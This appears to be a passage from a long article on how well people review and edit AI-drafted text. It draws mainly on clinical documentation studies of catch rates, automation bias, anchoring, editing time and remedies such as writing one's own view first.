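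| Additions | Wrong expansions | Errors caught | Combined catch rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 24 | 55% | 20 |
| 40 | 4 | 34 | 77% | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 14 | 32% | 30 |
| 2 | 22 | 8 | 32% | 16 |

In the last row, the hospital has switched to a model that rarely invents anything but is no better at abbreviations. The combined catch rate falls from 55% to 32%, even though the doctors review drafts as well as before and fewer errors reach the records. A hospital that tracked only the combined rate might conclude that its doctors had become careless.

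The kinds of errors in AI drafts may be changing as models improve. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) examined summaries of 100 emergency visits written by GPT-4, now an old model. Inaccuracies appeared in 10% of them, invented information in 42% and omissions of relevant information in 47%. According to *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* in Healthcare Purchasing News, Stanford researchers deployed a newer tool in August 2025. It ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and checked its draft in several steps. Its most common problem was missing information (25%), followed by factual mistakes (20%) and made-up content (2%), according to epocrates.

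The two evaluations covered different documents and may have defined errors differently, so the fall from 42% to 2% doesn't measure progress. But if fabrications are becoming rarer, most of the remaining errors are the kinds that doctors seem to catch least often.

The Stanford summaries also show why omissions are hard to find. Some of the missing information concerned events after the model had written its draft overnight, and some was in laboratory and pathology data stored outside the clinical notes. A doctor could not have found these omissions by comparing the draft with the notes the model had used. She had to know about the later events or check the laboratory and pathology data.

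In GPT-4's emergency summaries, inaccuracies and invented details were most common in the plan for further care, while omissions were most common in the patient's account of the problem and the physical examination findings. Most errors were minor, with an average potential for harm of 0.57 on a scale up to 7, and only three could have caused permanent harm. Doctors could therefore miss all three with little effect on a catch rate that counts all errors equally.

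### What edits to real notes can add

Guo and colleagues examined 713 edits that 73 clinicians in 33 specialties made to notes drafted by software from recorded appointments. Clinicians corrected misspelled names and wrong pronouns, changed a hospital stay to an emergency department visit, and altered the dose, joint or side of the body given in the note. In one note, a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of muscle and skin, was replaced with a suspected drug reaction after a test for the disease came back negative.

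Many of these look like corrections of plausible substitutions, so clinicians clearly catch some. They also added missing information, such as how a patient's symptoms had developed or that the patient lived with a spouse. At the word level, they made 556 insertions and 393 deletions. Someone who was at the appointment can compare the draft with their memory of it, so they are more likely to notice an omission than a doctor who has only a patient's written message.

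But these edits can't show what share of errors reviewers caught, because nobody knows how many errors the drafts contained. Guo and colleagues had no recordings to check the notes against and did not verify whether the drafts or the final notes were correct.

A low edit count can mean either that errors were rare or that reviewers missed them, and abbreviations are the clearest example. Only 32 of the 713 edits (4.5%) expanded, shortened or standardised an abbreviation, and the example given, a change from "right arm" to "R arm", did not correct an error. The software may rarely have got abbreviations wrong, or clinicians may have missed most of the mistakes, as they did in the children's emergency department.

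Editing can also make a text less complete. JUCM reports on a South Korean study in which notes edited by emergency doctors scored slightly lower for completeness than the original drafts (4.23 versus 4.34 out of 5). In a record of edits, deleting an invented detail looks the same as deleting a useful fact.

### Does experience help?

Experienced reviewers know more, so they should recognise more errors. The best-known test of this used mammograms instead of text. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The number of radiologists comes from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist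 Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

| Radiologists' experience | Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is in effect the share of wrong suggestions that radiologists caught. The very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, caught more than twice as many as the inexperienced ones but still missed over half.

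The fall from about 80% to 20% overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions because it also includes the benefit of correct ones. The radiologists never read the mammograms unaided, so the two effects can't be separated. If an inexperienced radiologist would be right 60% of the time alone, correct suggestions raise her accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lower it by 40. Collins's objection to the experiment on student grades also applies, since after ten correct suggestions in a row the radiologists had some reason to trust the eleventh. Sánchez adds that the AI was simulated, that its error rate was far higher than in systems hospitals use, and that no patient depended on the result.

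*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* did include unaided readings, and found that experience protected readers better.

The nine readers in the aneurysm study looked for weak, bulging blood vessels on brain scans with and without an AI's markings. Where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of scans as unremarkable, compared with 63.3% without the markings. The share fell from 60% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so experience may protect readers less than the last figure suggests.

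All of these readers knew which judgement to check, but an editor has to find the doubtful sentence first. Long experience of claims handling won't help the manager spot a wrong survey figure that looks normal. It is more likely to help her notice that the memo has too little about training.

An AI can also mislead people by leaving something out. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and was designed to include many AI errors, but it suggests that people may search less thoroughly for what a machine has not mentioned. That would make omissions in a draft even harder to catch.

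### Why a miss doesn't reveal its cause

Biro and colleagues considered several explanations for the doctors' misses, including automation bias, confirmation bias and fatigue, according to Medical Economics. The study counted the misses but did not test these explanations. A doctor may have approved the reply about stomach viruses for any of the reasons the manager might leave the 41% in the memo, such as anchoring, the halo effect or a wish to save effort. She might also have failed to recognise the symptoms even without a draft, and she would have sent the same message in every case.

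Some researchers define "automation bias" by the outcome alone. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* counts a trainee's answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, so a trainee who would have made the same mistake alone also counts as biased. In the aneurysm study, inexperienced readers treated 23 of 30 scans as at least slightly suspicious when they saw the AI's false markings, but they had done so for 11 of the 30 without the AI, so only the difference of 12 is evidence of the AI's influence.

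Knowing that the AI influenced people doesn't identify which bias was responsible. In an experiment Sánchez cites, the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. If people follow a colleague's wrong advice as readily as an AI's, much of what looks like automation bias may be a general tendency to take advice, which is partly reasonable.

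In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they revised a reading after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the category, they were fairly evenly divided between saying that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, saying that they trusted it more than their own first judgement, and giving another or an unclear reason. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Catching something overlooked is a useful second look, and only trusting the AI over one's own judgement resembles automation bias. But people are often wrong about what influenced them, as the students who rated the Belgian teacher were.

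The researchers could use a follow-up question to separate missing knowledge from the other causes. After the simulation, they could show the doctors who had missed the ketoacidosis a similar message from another parent, without a draft, and ask what might be wrong with the child. A doctor who now suspected ketoacidosis would probably have known enough to catch the first error. The researchers would still need to vary the drafts to find out why she missed it.

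## Whether human review improves the final result

Even if reviewers miss most of a draft's errors, as the doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation did, their review could still improve the text. But reviewers also sometimes change sentences that were right, which could make the text worse, and the share of errors they catch doesn't measure this. To find out whether review helps, researchers need to know how often the reviewer is right when the model is wrong and how often the reviewer is right when the model is right.

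Suppose the manager's memo makes 30 statements, of which 27 are true. She corrects one of the three false ones, so she is right in 33% of the cases where the model is wrong. She also changes one true statement from memory and gets it wrong, so she is right in 26 of the 27 cases where the model is right, or 96%. The general formula is:

share right after review = (share the model gets wrong × chance she is right there) + (share the model gets right × chance she is right there)

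In this example, the formula gives (10% × 33%) + (90% × 96%), or about 90%, which is what the memo scored before her review. A better draft is harder to improve. If only one of the 30 statements is false and she still has a one-in-three chance of correcting it, her review makes the memo less accurate on average when she introduces errors into more than about 1.1% of the true statements. However, the formula counts all errors equally, and correcting the 41% may matter more than correcting several small slips.

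### Nearly 4,000 questions, with and without help

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured both probabilities. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 test questions, such as whether a chatbot was being deceptive or a plan for a robot was safe. Participants answered questions rather than editing prose. Some worked alone, while others saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, in random order and each with a short rationale. Three people judged each question under each condition, and the researchers took the most common answer.

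Working alone, Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items. The table converts the results into numbers per 1,000 items.

| | People alone | People who saw Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet wrong, people right | 127 | 71 |
| Sonnet wrong, people wrong | 220 | 276 |
| Sonnet right, people right | 498 | 546 |
| Sonnet right, people wrong | 155 | 107 |
| People right in total | 625 | 617 |

Sonnet's suggestions barely changed people's total accuracy, which was 62.5% without them and 61.7% with them, because two larger changes almost cancelled out. When Sonnet was right, people's accuracy was 7.3 percentage points higher with the suggestions, at about 84%. When Sonnet was wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, so they corrected 44% fewer of its errors.

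The same pattern appeared when Google's Gemini split each task into smaller questions and filled in most of the answers for people to review. Accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% where Gemini was wrong and rose by 11.5 points where it was right. Overall accuracy rose slightly, to 64.5%. Both kinds of help also made people worse at recognising dangerous robot plans, though better at recognising safe ones. On detailed plans that were unsafe, people were right 89.7% of the time alone, 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's help.

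These comparisons are observational because the researchers ran the conditions as separate studies with different participants, and their records don't show random assignment. The advice also differed from the answers used to score the model. On the factual and cultural questions, Sonnet could search the web when tested alone but not when it advised people. With Sonnet's suggestions, accuracy on one set of 300 factual questions fell by 26.3 percentage points, or about 79 questions. The net loss across all 3,957 items was about 32. Without that set, accuracy would have been about one point higher with Sonnet's help than without it, so part of the loss may come from unusually poor advice.

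Poor advice doesn't explain everything, because people often rejected a right answer that was on the screen. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, only 11% of people who chose a suggestion picked the right one on a test of spotting lies, and 16% did on a test about which of two replies a person had preferred. Choosing at random among the three suggestions would have been right a third of the time. The participants didn't know which answer Sonnet preferred, so they can't simply have deferred to its ranking. Perhaps its rationale for the wrong answer was more convincing, or perhaps people and models find the same wrong answers attractive.

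People could still have contributed, since always choosing correctly between Sonnet and the people working alone would have given 78% accuracy. People's errors also overlapped less with a model's (a correlation of 0.41) than Sonnet's did with Gemini's (0.60), which is a reason not to replace human reviewers with a second model. But it is hard to know whom to believe on a given item. In 260 configurations, Shi and colleagues tried rules based on how confident the person and the model were. Even the best rule for each configuration scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the person and the model.

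### Better than the person or better than the draft?

People who saw Sonnet's suggestions scored 61.7%, about the same as people alone but lower than Sonnet alone. A study can therefore find that people do better with an AI draft than without one, even though their edits make the draft worse.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI working alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision. Tasks where people created something, such as a text, looked more promising, but they supplied only about a tenth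 of the results. The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so most of the systems were far weaker than current ones.

The distinction becomes more important as models improve. Shi and colleagues chose tests on which models often fail. If Sonnet had been right 95% of the time and the two probabilities had stayed the same, help would have clearly improved people's scores, from 74% to 80%, but they would still have done worse than Sonnet alone.

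People answering a questionnaire have to respond to every item, but a sentence in a draft stays as it is unless the editor changes it. An editor's two probabilities are therefore probably further apart than those in the table, with very few correct sentences spoiled and many incorrect ones left unchanged.

### Emergency notes in Seoul

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), a South Korean study, compared notes written without AI, unedited AI drafts and edited drafts. Six doctors wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases. After an hour's break, they received the same cases in a different order, each with a draft to edit. The drafts came from a small model the team had trained on 592 of the hospital's own cases. Three other doctors rated every note from 1 to 5 without knowing how it was written.

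| | Written by hand | Unedited draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

The edited notes scored higher than the handwritten ones on every measure. Compared with the unedited drafts, they were more concise but less complete and less correct. Shortening a text can be expected to make it less complete, and the notes stayed equally useful. The fall in correctness is more surprising, but it was only 0.07 points, and the raters agreed poorly on this measure. They had also seen each unedited draft six times, once for each doctor who edited it, and may have begun to recognise it. When the researchers counted only the first time each rater saw a case, the edited notes were still more concise than the drafts, but the other differences were no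 longer significant. The safest interpretation is that editing made the notes more concise but not more accurate.

The doctors had little to correct. A check of the 50 drafts found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed the invention, and the one who missed it was the least experienced. The details missing from the drafts were also missing from 21 of the doctors' 36 corresponding handwritten notes. Song and colleagues conclude that these details were probably not critical. The overlap could also mean that the doctors and the model miss the same things, in which case review would rarely help.

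Editing made notes more useful when the emergency doctors had treated the patient alone. When the patient had also needed a specialist, the unedited draft scored higher for usefulness than either the handwritten or the edited note. This may be because the emergency doctors knew less about the specialist's part of the treatment, although the study didn't test this.

The advantage over handwritten notes is less certain than it appears in the table, because the doctors all wrote by hand first. By the time they edited the drafts, they had already read each case and decided what to say about it, which probably also explains part of the time saved. The median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32, which is very little time to read a draft and compare it with a patient's record.

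### Eye patients in Kyoto

A randomised trial in Kyoto found that editing improved drafts considerably. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) gave doctors in an eye department the records of six invented patients. Eight doctors edited drafts from a small Gemini model, and nine wrote the same documents without AI, using matching templates. Eye specialists rated each document's quality from 0 to 10.

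| | Written without AI | Unedited draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.9 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Referral letter | 6.8 | 5.3 | 8.0 |

The edited drafts scored higher than both the doctors' own documents and the unedited drafts, so the doctors and the model each added something the other lacked. Takayama and colleagues suggest that the model found and organised the information, which left the doctors free to judge it. In the main analysis, the edited drafts' advantage over documents written without AI was statistically significant for referral letters but not for summaries.

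The trial was small, and only one specialist rated each patient's documents. Two of the five raters had written the invented records, and the department had helped develop the software. These limitations would not obviously favour edited drafts over unedited ones, the comparison that showed the largest gap.

The scores from Seoul and Kyoto aren't comparable, because different raters used different scales. But the unedited drafts were better than the doctors' own notes in Seoul and worse in Kyoto. Editing improved the drafts much more in Kyoto, as expected from the meta-analysis. A hospital that wants to know how much its doctors should change could start by checking whether its drafts are better or worse than the doctors' own notes.

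### What doctors in London would sign

AI drafts can be better than the texts they replace because people under time pressure often write poorly. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a study of 1,294 hospital stays. GPT-4o mini wrote discharge summaries for half of the stays from the patients' records, and the other half had summaries that clinicians had written at the time. Twelve doctors who regularly write such summaries assessed them without knowing which ones the AI had written. They would have signed 92% of the AI summaries with at most minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians' summaries.

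The AI summaries also seemed safer. Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, reports that 26.2% of them scored 3 or more for potential harm from missing or incorrect information, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians' summaries. For the sections on follow-up plans, the figures were 26.8% and 51.5%.

A doctor's approval didn't mean that a summary was free of problems. Doctors judged 92% of the AI summaries fit to sign, yet 26.2% had a harm score of at least 3. Even if the 8% that weren't approved all scored that high, at least 18% of the AI summaries must have received both approval and a harm score of at least 3. The doctors may have thought that a minor change would solve the problem, such as adding a missing test result that the patient might depend on.

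The study compared unedited AI summaries with clinicians' summaries and did not test the effect of doctors editing the AI version. Signing was also hypothetical, since the patients had gone home long before. Results from other hospitals have been less favorable to AI. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, a 2025 study of 100 hospital stays in San Francisco, found similar overall quality but more errors in the AI versions. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a Dutch study by Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), found the AI versions less complete than the doctors' and about equally correct.

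### When a light edit is the right one

Light editing can be a sign of anchoring or automation bias, but it's also what a careful reviewer would do to a good draft. Suppose 95% of a model's statements about staffing are true, and a manager vaguely doubts 40% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 statements, she will doubt 20 that are false and about 48 that are true, so roughly 70% of her doubts are unfounded.

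A reviewer might doubt 68 statements in a draft, 20 of which are false. If she rewrote them all from memory, she would correct at most 20 and could make up to 48 true ones false. She would do better to look each one up, then change the 20 false statements and leave the other 48 alone. Someone who compared the draft with the final text would see edits to only 2% of the statements and might think she had barely read it, although she had made 68 checks. Thirty false statements would remain because she never doubted them.

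When a reviewer can't look something up, she is usually right to keep the draft's version if the model is more reliable than her memory. The benchmark for combining two estimates leads to the same conclusion for numbers. Where she knows more than the model, for example about how her own department trains new staff, she should edit heavily, even if the draft reads well.

The number of edits is therefore a poor target for a hospital or an employer. Staff who were required to change at least a tenth of every draft could comply by swapping synonyms.

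### What it costs to check

The Dartmouth researchers warned that AI drafts may cost doctors time, but their study didn't measure time. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), the paper behind it, estimates how much editing a draft would need by comparing it with a clinician's own reply. A program splits the clinician's reply into sentences, and a specially trained language model decides whether the draft already covers each one. Anything missing counts as an expected addition, and anything in the draft that matches nothing in the reply counts as an expected deletion:

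score = 2 × matches ÷ (2 × matches + additions + deletions)

Suppose a doctor's reply has four points. The draft covers two of them and adds six others. The doctor would have to make two additions and six deletions, so the score is 4 ÷ (4 + 2 + 6), or 33%. A draft that needed no editing would score 100%.

Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took medicine for acid reflux and wrote that she kept feeling sick. The draft suggested changes to her diet, but the doctor asked whether she might be pregnant. A doctor who started from that draft would have to delete the advice and think of the question. The researchers also trained models on a mixture of doctors' and AI replies, which cut the estimated editing by 26%.

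The Dartmouth score is based on the assumption that doctors would edit a draft until it matched what they would have written themselves, but real doctors often don't. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, for example, doctors barely shortened drafts that were about five times as long as their own replies. The score may therefore overestimate how much doctors edit and be a better measure of how much editing a draft needs. If so, doctors will lose less time than predicted, but messages will be longer and some questions will go unasked. The Dartmouth team plans to measure editing time next.

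Studies that did record time have had mixed results. In Kyoto, doctors with drafts finished summaries about a minute faster than doctors without them, but took almost a minute longer on referral letters. Both differences could be due to chance. Takayama and colleagues suggest that doctors vary more in how they write referral letters, so a rigid template gives them more to change. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Xi, 2026) describes a comparison of two products that draft notes from appointments. Both improved some measures of burnout but still made clinically significant errors. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports lower burnout and modest time savings among 11 doctors who used Stanford's summary tool for ten weeks. Drafts may make work less tiring even when they save little time.

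Checking a draft thoroughly can take far longer than editing it. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Goldsmith, 2026) describes an earlier and much smaller Imperial study in which doctors compared AI summaries with the patients' notes. Each assessment took about ten minutes, whereas doctors in Seoul spent 32 seconds on each edited note. A routine check would be quicker, because the London patients had stayed in hospital for 15 days on average and the doctors had to fill in a form. But ten minutes is still a more realistic estimate than 32 seconds of the time needed to verify a long record.

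Reviewers can't check some statements against the record, however much effort they make. In three of Goldsmith's nine final test cases, the doctors said they would have to ask the team that had treated the patient, because the notes didn't contain enough information.

The manager faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Checking all 30 statements in her memo would take two hours. If she could write the memo herself in 90 minutes, including the time to look up her figures, the draft would save her time only if she skipped some of the checks. Reports of time saved therefore mean little unless someone also measures the errors that remain.

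More time doesn't guarantee better judgement. In Shi and colleagues' study, some kinds of help made people much slower without consistently making them more accurate.

### Who pays for an error

The value of a check depends on how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. When one statement in 30 is false, the manager finds one error for every two hours of checking. That is worthwhile if a typical error would cause at least two hours of extra work or equivalent harm. The 41% figure is probably worth checking because the director may base a decision on it, but the number of desks on the second floor probably isn't.

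If the model improves until only one statement in 300 is false, then by the same calculation checking is worthwhile only when a missed error would waste at least 20 hours. A sensible reviewer may therefore respond to better drafts by checking less. The memos will contain fewer errors overall, but she will miss a larger share of them.

The manager spends her own time on the check, but the company and its trainees suffer most of the damage from a bad decision. If she bears only a tenth of that damage, a check at the original error rate benefits her only when the total damage from an error exceeds 20 hours. She will therefore skip many checks that the company would want her to make. She would do this even without any bias, but she would skip more if a bias made the draft seem more reliable than it is.

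Workers' own accounts suggest that incentives and trust both affect how carefully they review AI output. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used AI at work and collected 936 examples of how they had used it. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own abilities reported more. Some said they lacked time to examine the output or didn't consider doing so part of their job, and others didn't know how to improve it. Because these are self-reports, they can show what people believe held them back, but not whether more time would have helped them catch more errors.

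Employers can make a reviewer bear some of the consequences of errors by holding her accountable. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform simulated flight tasks with a computer aid that sometimes made mistakes. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. This is some evidence that accountability can make people check more, although monitoring instruments differs from reviewing prose.

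A signature creates accountability only if someone is likely to discover an error and trace it to the person who signed. The manager's director will notice if the memo is late, but may never look up the survey. If the company also judges her by how many memos she completes, she has much more reason to be fast than to be right. In a hospital, a wrong discharge summary may first cause trouble weeks later, for a family doctor who has never met the person who approved it.

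Accountability can also be unfair if the reviewer has no realistic way to do the job. A doctor with half a minute per note can read the draft, but she can't compare it with two weeks of records. If her employer holds her responsible for every error without giving her the ten minutes she needs for that comparison, the policy mostly determines who gets blamed.

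## What reduces the influence of the draft

The manager won't spend two hours checking a memo she could write herself in 90 minutes. But she can change the order in which she works, the wording of her prompt, what she does while reading and the kind of help she asks for. Her employer can change how it trains people and audits their work. Researchers have tested most of these remedies, though often on prices or diagnoses instead of drafts. Many of the remedies tend to reduce the influence of good drafts as well as bad ones.

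### Writing something down first

If the manager writes down her own view before she reads the draft, she can compare the two. Once she has read the draft, she can no longer tell what she would have thought without it.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an AI's assessment has less influence on people who record their own answers before seeing it. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven of them saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray, and eight answered first. When the AI marked a finding as present, the radiologists who saw its assessment from the start agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. The gap was 11 percentage points for findings that needed no urgent care and only two for critical ones. Answering first took no extra time.

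Answering first didn't make the radiologists more accurate, however. Both groups were right on about 90% of findings, while the AI alone was right on 94%. On the findings where experts usually agree, the radiologists who answered first did slightly better when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly worse when it was right (94% against 96%). After seeing the AI's assessment, they revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and they kept their own answer in about 95% of the cases where the AI disagreed. They may have anchored on their own first answers instead of the AI's.

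Two experiments have tried the same idea with generated text. For *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people for arguments in support of a health claim, such as that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of illness. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and half had to write three ideas of their own first. The ideas of those who wrote first shared less wording with the model's (0.65 against 0.90 on a measure of overlap). These participants also felt more strongly that the text was theirs and took about two minutes longer. Part of the difference in wording follows from the design, since they couldn't copy from the model while writing their first three ideas. The researchers told participants not to worry about whether their ideas were true, so the experiment can't show whether writing first helps people catch errors.

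A larger experiment suggests that the benefit depends on how much time people have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) had 393 people play a city councillor deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had polluted if all lawsuits were dropped. Participants read seven documents of varying reliability and wrote an essay justifying their decision. Depending on their group, they could use a chatbot with access to the documents for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements of how trustworthy a source was, and lost points for invented content, repetition and writing errors.

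| When the chatbot was available | Average score with 10 minutes | Average score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People given ten minutes did better if they had the chatbot from the start, while those given 30 minutes seemed to do better if they began alone. This reversal was statistically significant, but the differences among people given 30 minutes were not. The extra time helped people who began alone find about two more arguments that the chatbot hadn't given them, but people who had the chatbot from the start found almost no extra arguments of this kind. This would be expected if early answers anchored them, or if they felt they had enough.

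Among people given 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot late scored no higher than those who never had it, but their essays were less one-sided. The difference between the number of arguments on each side averaged 3.42 with the late chatbot and 4.41 without it, though both groups made about the same number of arguments in total. During the last ten minutes, eight people who had argued only against the offer added points in its favour that the chatbot had mentioned. Essays by people with constant access had a similarly small difference (3.34) but contained fewer arguments.

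Few participants pasted in the chatbot's text, so their use of it was closer to consulting an adviser than to editing a draft. Some writers already do their own writing before they consult a chatbot. In the essay experiment by Christenson and colleagues, most students with a chatbot used it in the last fifth of the session.

If the model is better than the person, writing first may make the result worse. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 doctors difficult cases to diagnose with a version of GPT-4. Those who saw the model's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards. The three-point gap between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, but the doctors who saw the analysis first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The model alone averaged 87%, so the doctors in this experiment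 had little to gain from resisting its influence.

### Keeping her view out of the prompt

In the experiment by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first often got their own diagnoses back from the model. They pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, although the researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering those answers. The researchers examined 58 conversations. When the model had been given a doctor's three suggested diagnoses, its own list included all three 48% of the time. When it had not been given them, its list included all three of a comparable doctor's suggestions only 3% of the time.

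The manager should therefore write her notes but keep them out of the prompt. This has no downside, though it doesn't remove the model's default stance. She can counter that stance by asking for a second memo that makes the strongest case against remote days. The model's ability to argue against remote days isn't evidence that they are a bad idea, but the second memo may remind her of something the first left out, such as the difficulty of training new staff.

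None of the experiments described here has tested whether editors who get a memo for each side write a fairer or more accurate memo themselves. The closest evidence comes from the people in Zhi and colleagues' experiment who added arguments for the other side, and from *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026), in which help from one model made people's essay ideas more alike but help from two models did not.

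### Arguing against the draft

One remedy for anchoring, which psychologists call "considering the opposite", is to list reasons why the anchor might be wrong before giving an estimate. This should help if the selective accessibility model is right.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested whether thinking of reasons against a suggested figure reduces its influence. An experimenter brought a dented ten-year-old Opel to 60 German car mechanics and dealers and asked whether it was still worth repairing. He said he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks, or in other cases 5,000. An independent expert had estimated that a dealer would buy it for 3,300 and sell it for 4,500. All 60 could inspect the car, but half of them first had to give reasons against the experimenter's figure. Their own estimates then depended less on that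 figure than the other half's did.

The paper also describes an American experiment in which people compared the chance of a Republican winning the next presidential election with the last two digits of their social security number. The digits influenced the estimates of people who gave no reasons, or who gave a reason that supported the number, but had no significant effect on people who gave a reason against it. An earlier team had warned people that an anchor would distort their estimates, and in which direction, but the warning did not reduce the effect. Akter and colleagues told school analysts to be sceptical, and this had little effect either. Giving people a specific task may help more than telling them to be careful.

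The theory behind the remedy has fared poorly in replications, but the remedy could work for another reason, and it is easy to apply to a draft. The manager could ask why 41% might be too high, and might remember several insurers that called their staff back to the office. She could also ask how the memo would begin if the director's main worry were training. But the evidence so far concerns numbers, and nobody in these studies edited a text.

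The exercise can also push people away from a reliable anchor. In the earlier example about training times, the manager's best estimate was 66 days, close to the draft's 70, because the model was more reliable than she was. If arguing against the draft led her to give the model's estimates and her own equal weight, her estimate would drop to 60. Over many such estimates, her error variance would rise from 20 to about 31. Considering the opposite is most useful when she has reason to think the draft has too much influence, or when she can check her doubts by looking something up.

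### Making people stop before they accept

Many people won't question a draft unless something makes them. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested software designed to make people question an AI's suggestions. In the study, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. In two ordinary designs, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the other three, people had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it or choose their own answer before it appeared.

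People followed wrong suggestions less often with the three demanding designs, but they still accepted some that they would have avoided working alone. The designs that reduced these errors the most were also the ones people liked least. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than those who don't.

A writing program could likewise ask for a short outline before it displays a draft. But nobody in this experiment edited a draft, and choosing between ingredients takes much less effort than judging a page of argument. The ratings also suggest that many users would switch such a feature off if they could. An employer could make it compulsory, but some staff would then probably enter a meaningless outline to reach the draft.

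### Comments in place of a rewritten text

The manager could also write a rough memo herself and ask the model to comment on it. Her text, rather than the model's, would then stay unless she decided to change it.

*AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot that could rewrite whole passages with a program that put short comments in the margin. The title refers to how the program attaches, or "anchors", each comment to a particular passage, not to anchoring bias. In an hour-long session, 22 students revised four sample essays written by other people, two with each tool. With each tool, they revised one essay for grammar, word choice and style, and the other for the structure of its argument.

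| Correcting grammar and style | Chatbot | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Words pasted at a time | 199 | 35 |
| Share of the essay changed | 22.5% | 6.8% |

One student admitted having "kind of just copy-pasted the whole revised essay" from the chatbot after reading it over. With comments, students made smaller changes where they were needed, and felt more in control and more like the main contributor. When the task was to improve the structure, they still pasted less text at a time with comments than with the chatbot, but changed about as much of the essay.

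The students reported higher mental demand with comments than with the chatbot, averaging 81 and 52 respectively on a standard workload questionnaire. They took about the same time with both tools, but each task had a limit of eight minutes. The manager would also need to produce a text to comment on, so she would lose most of the time that a draft saves.

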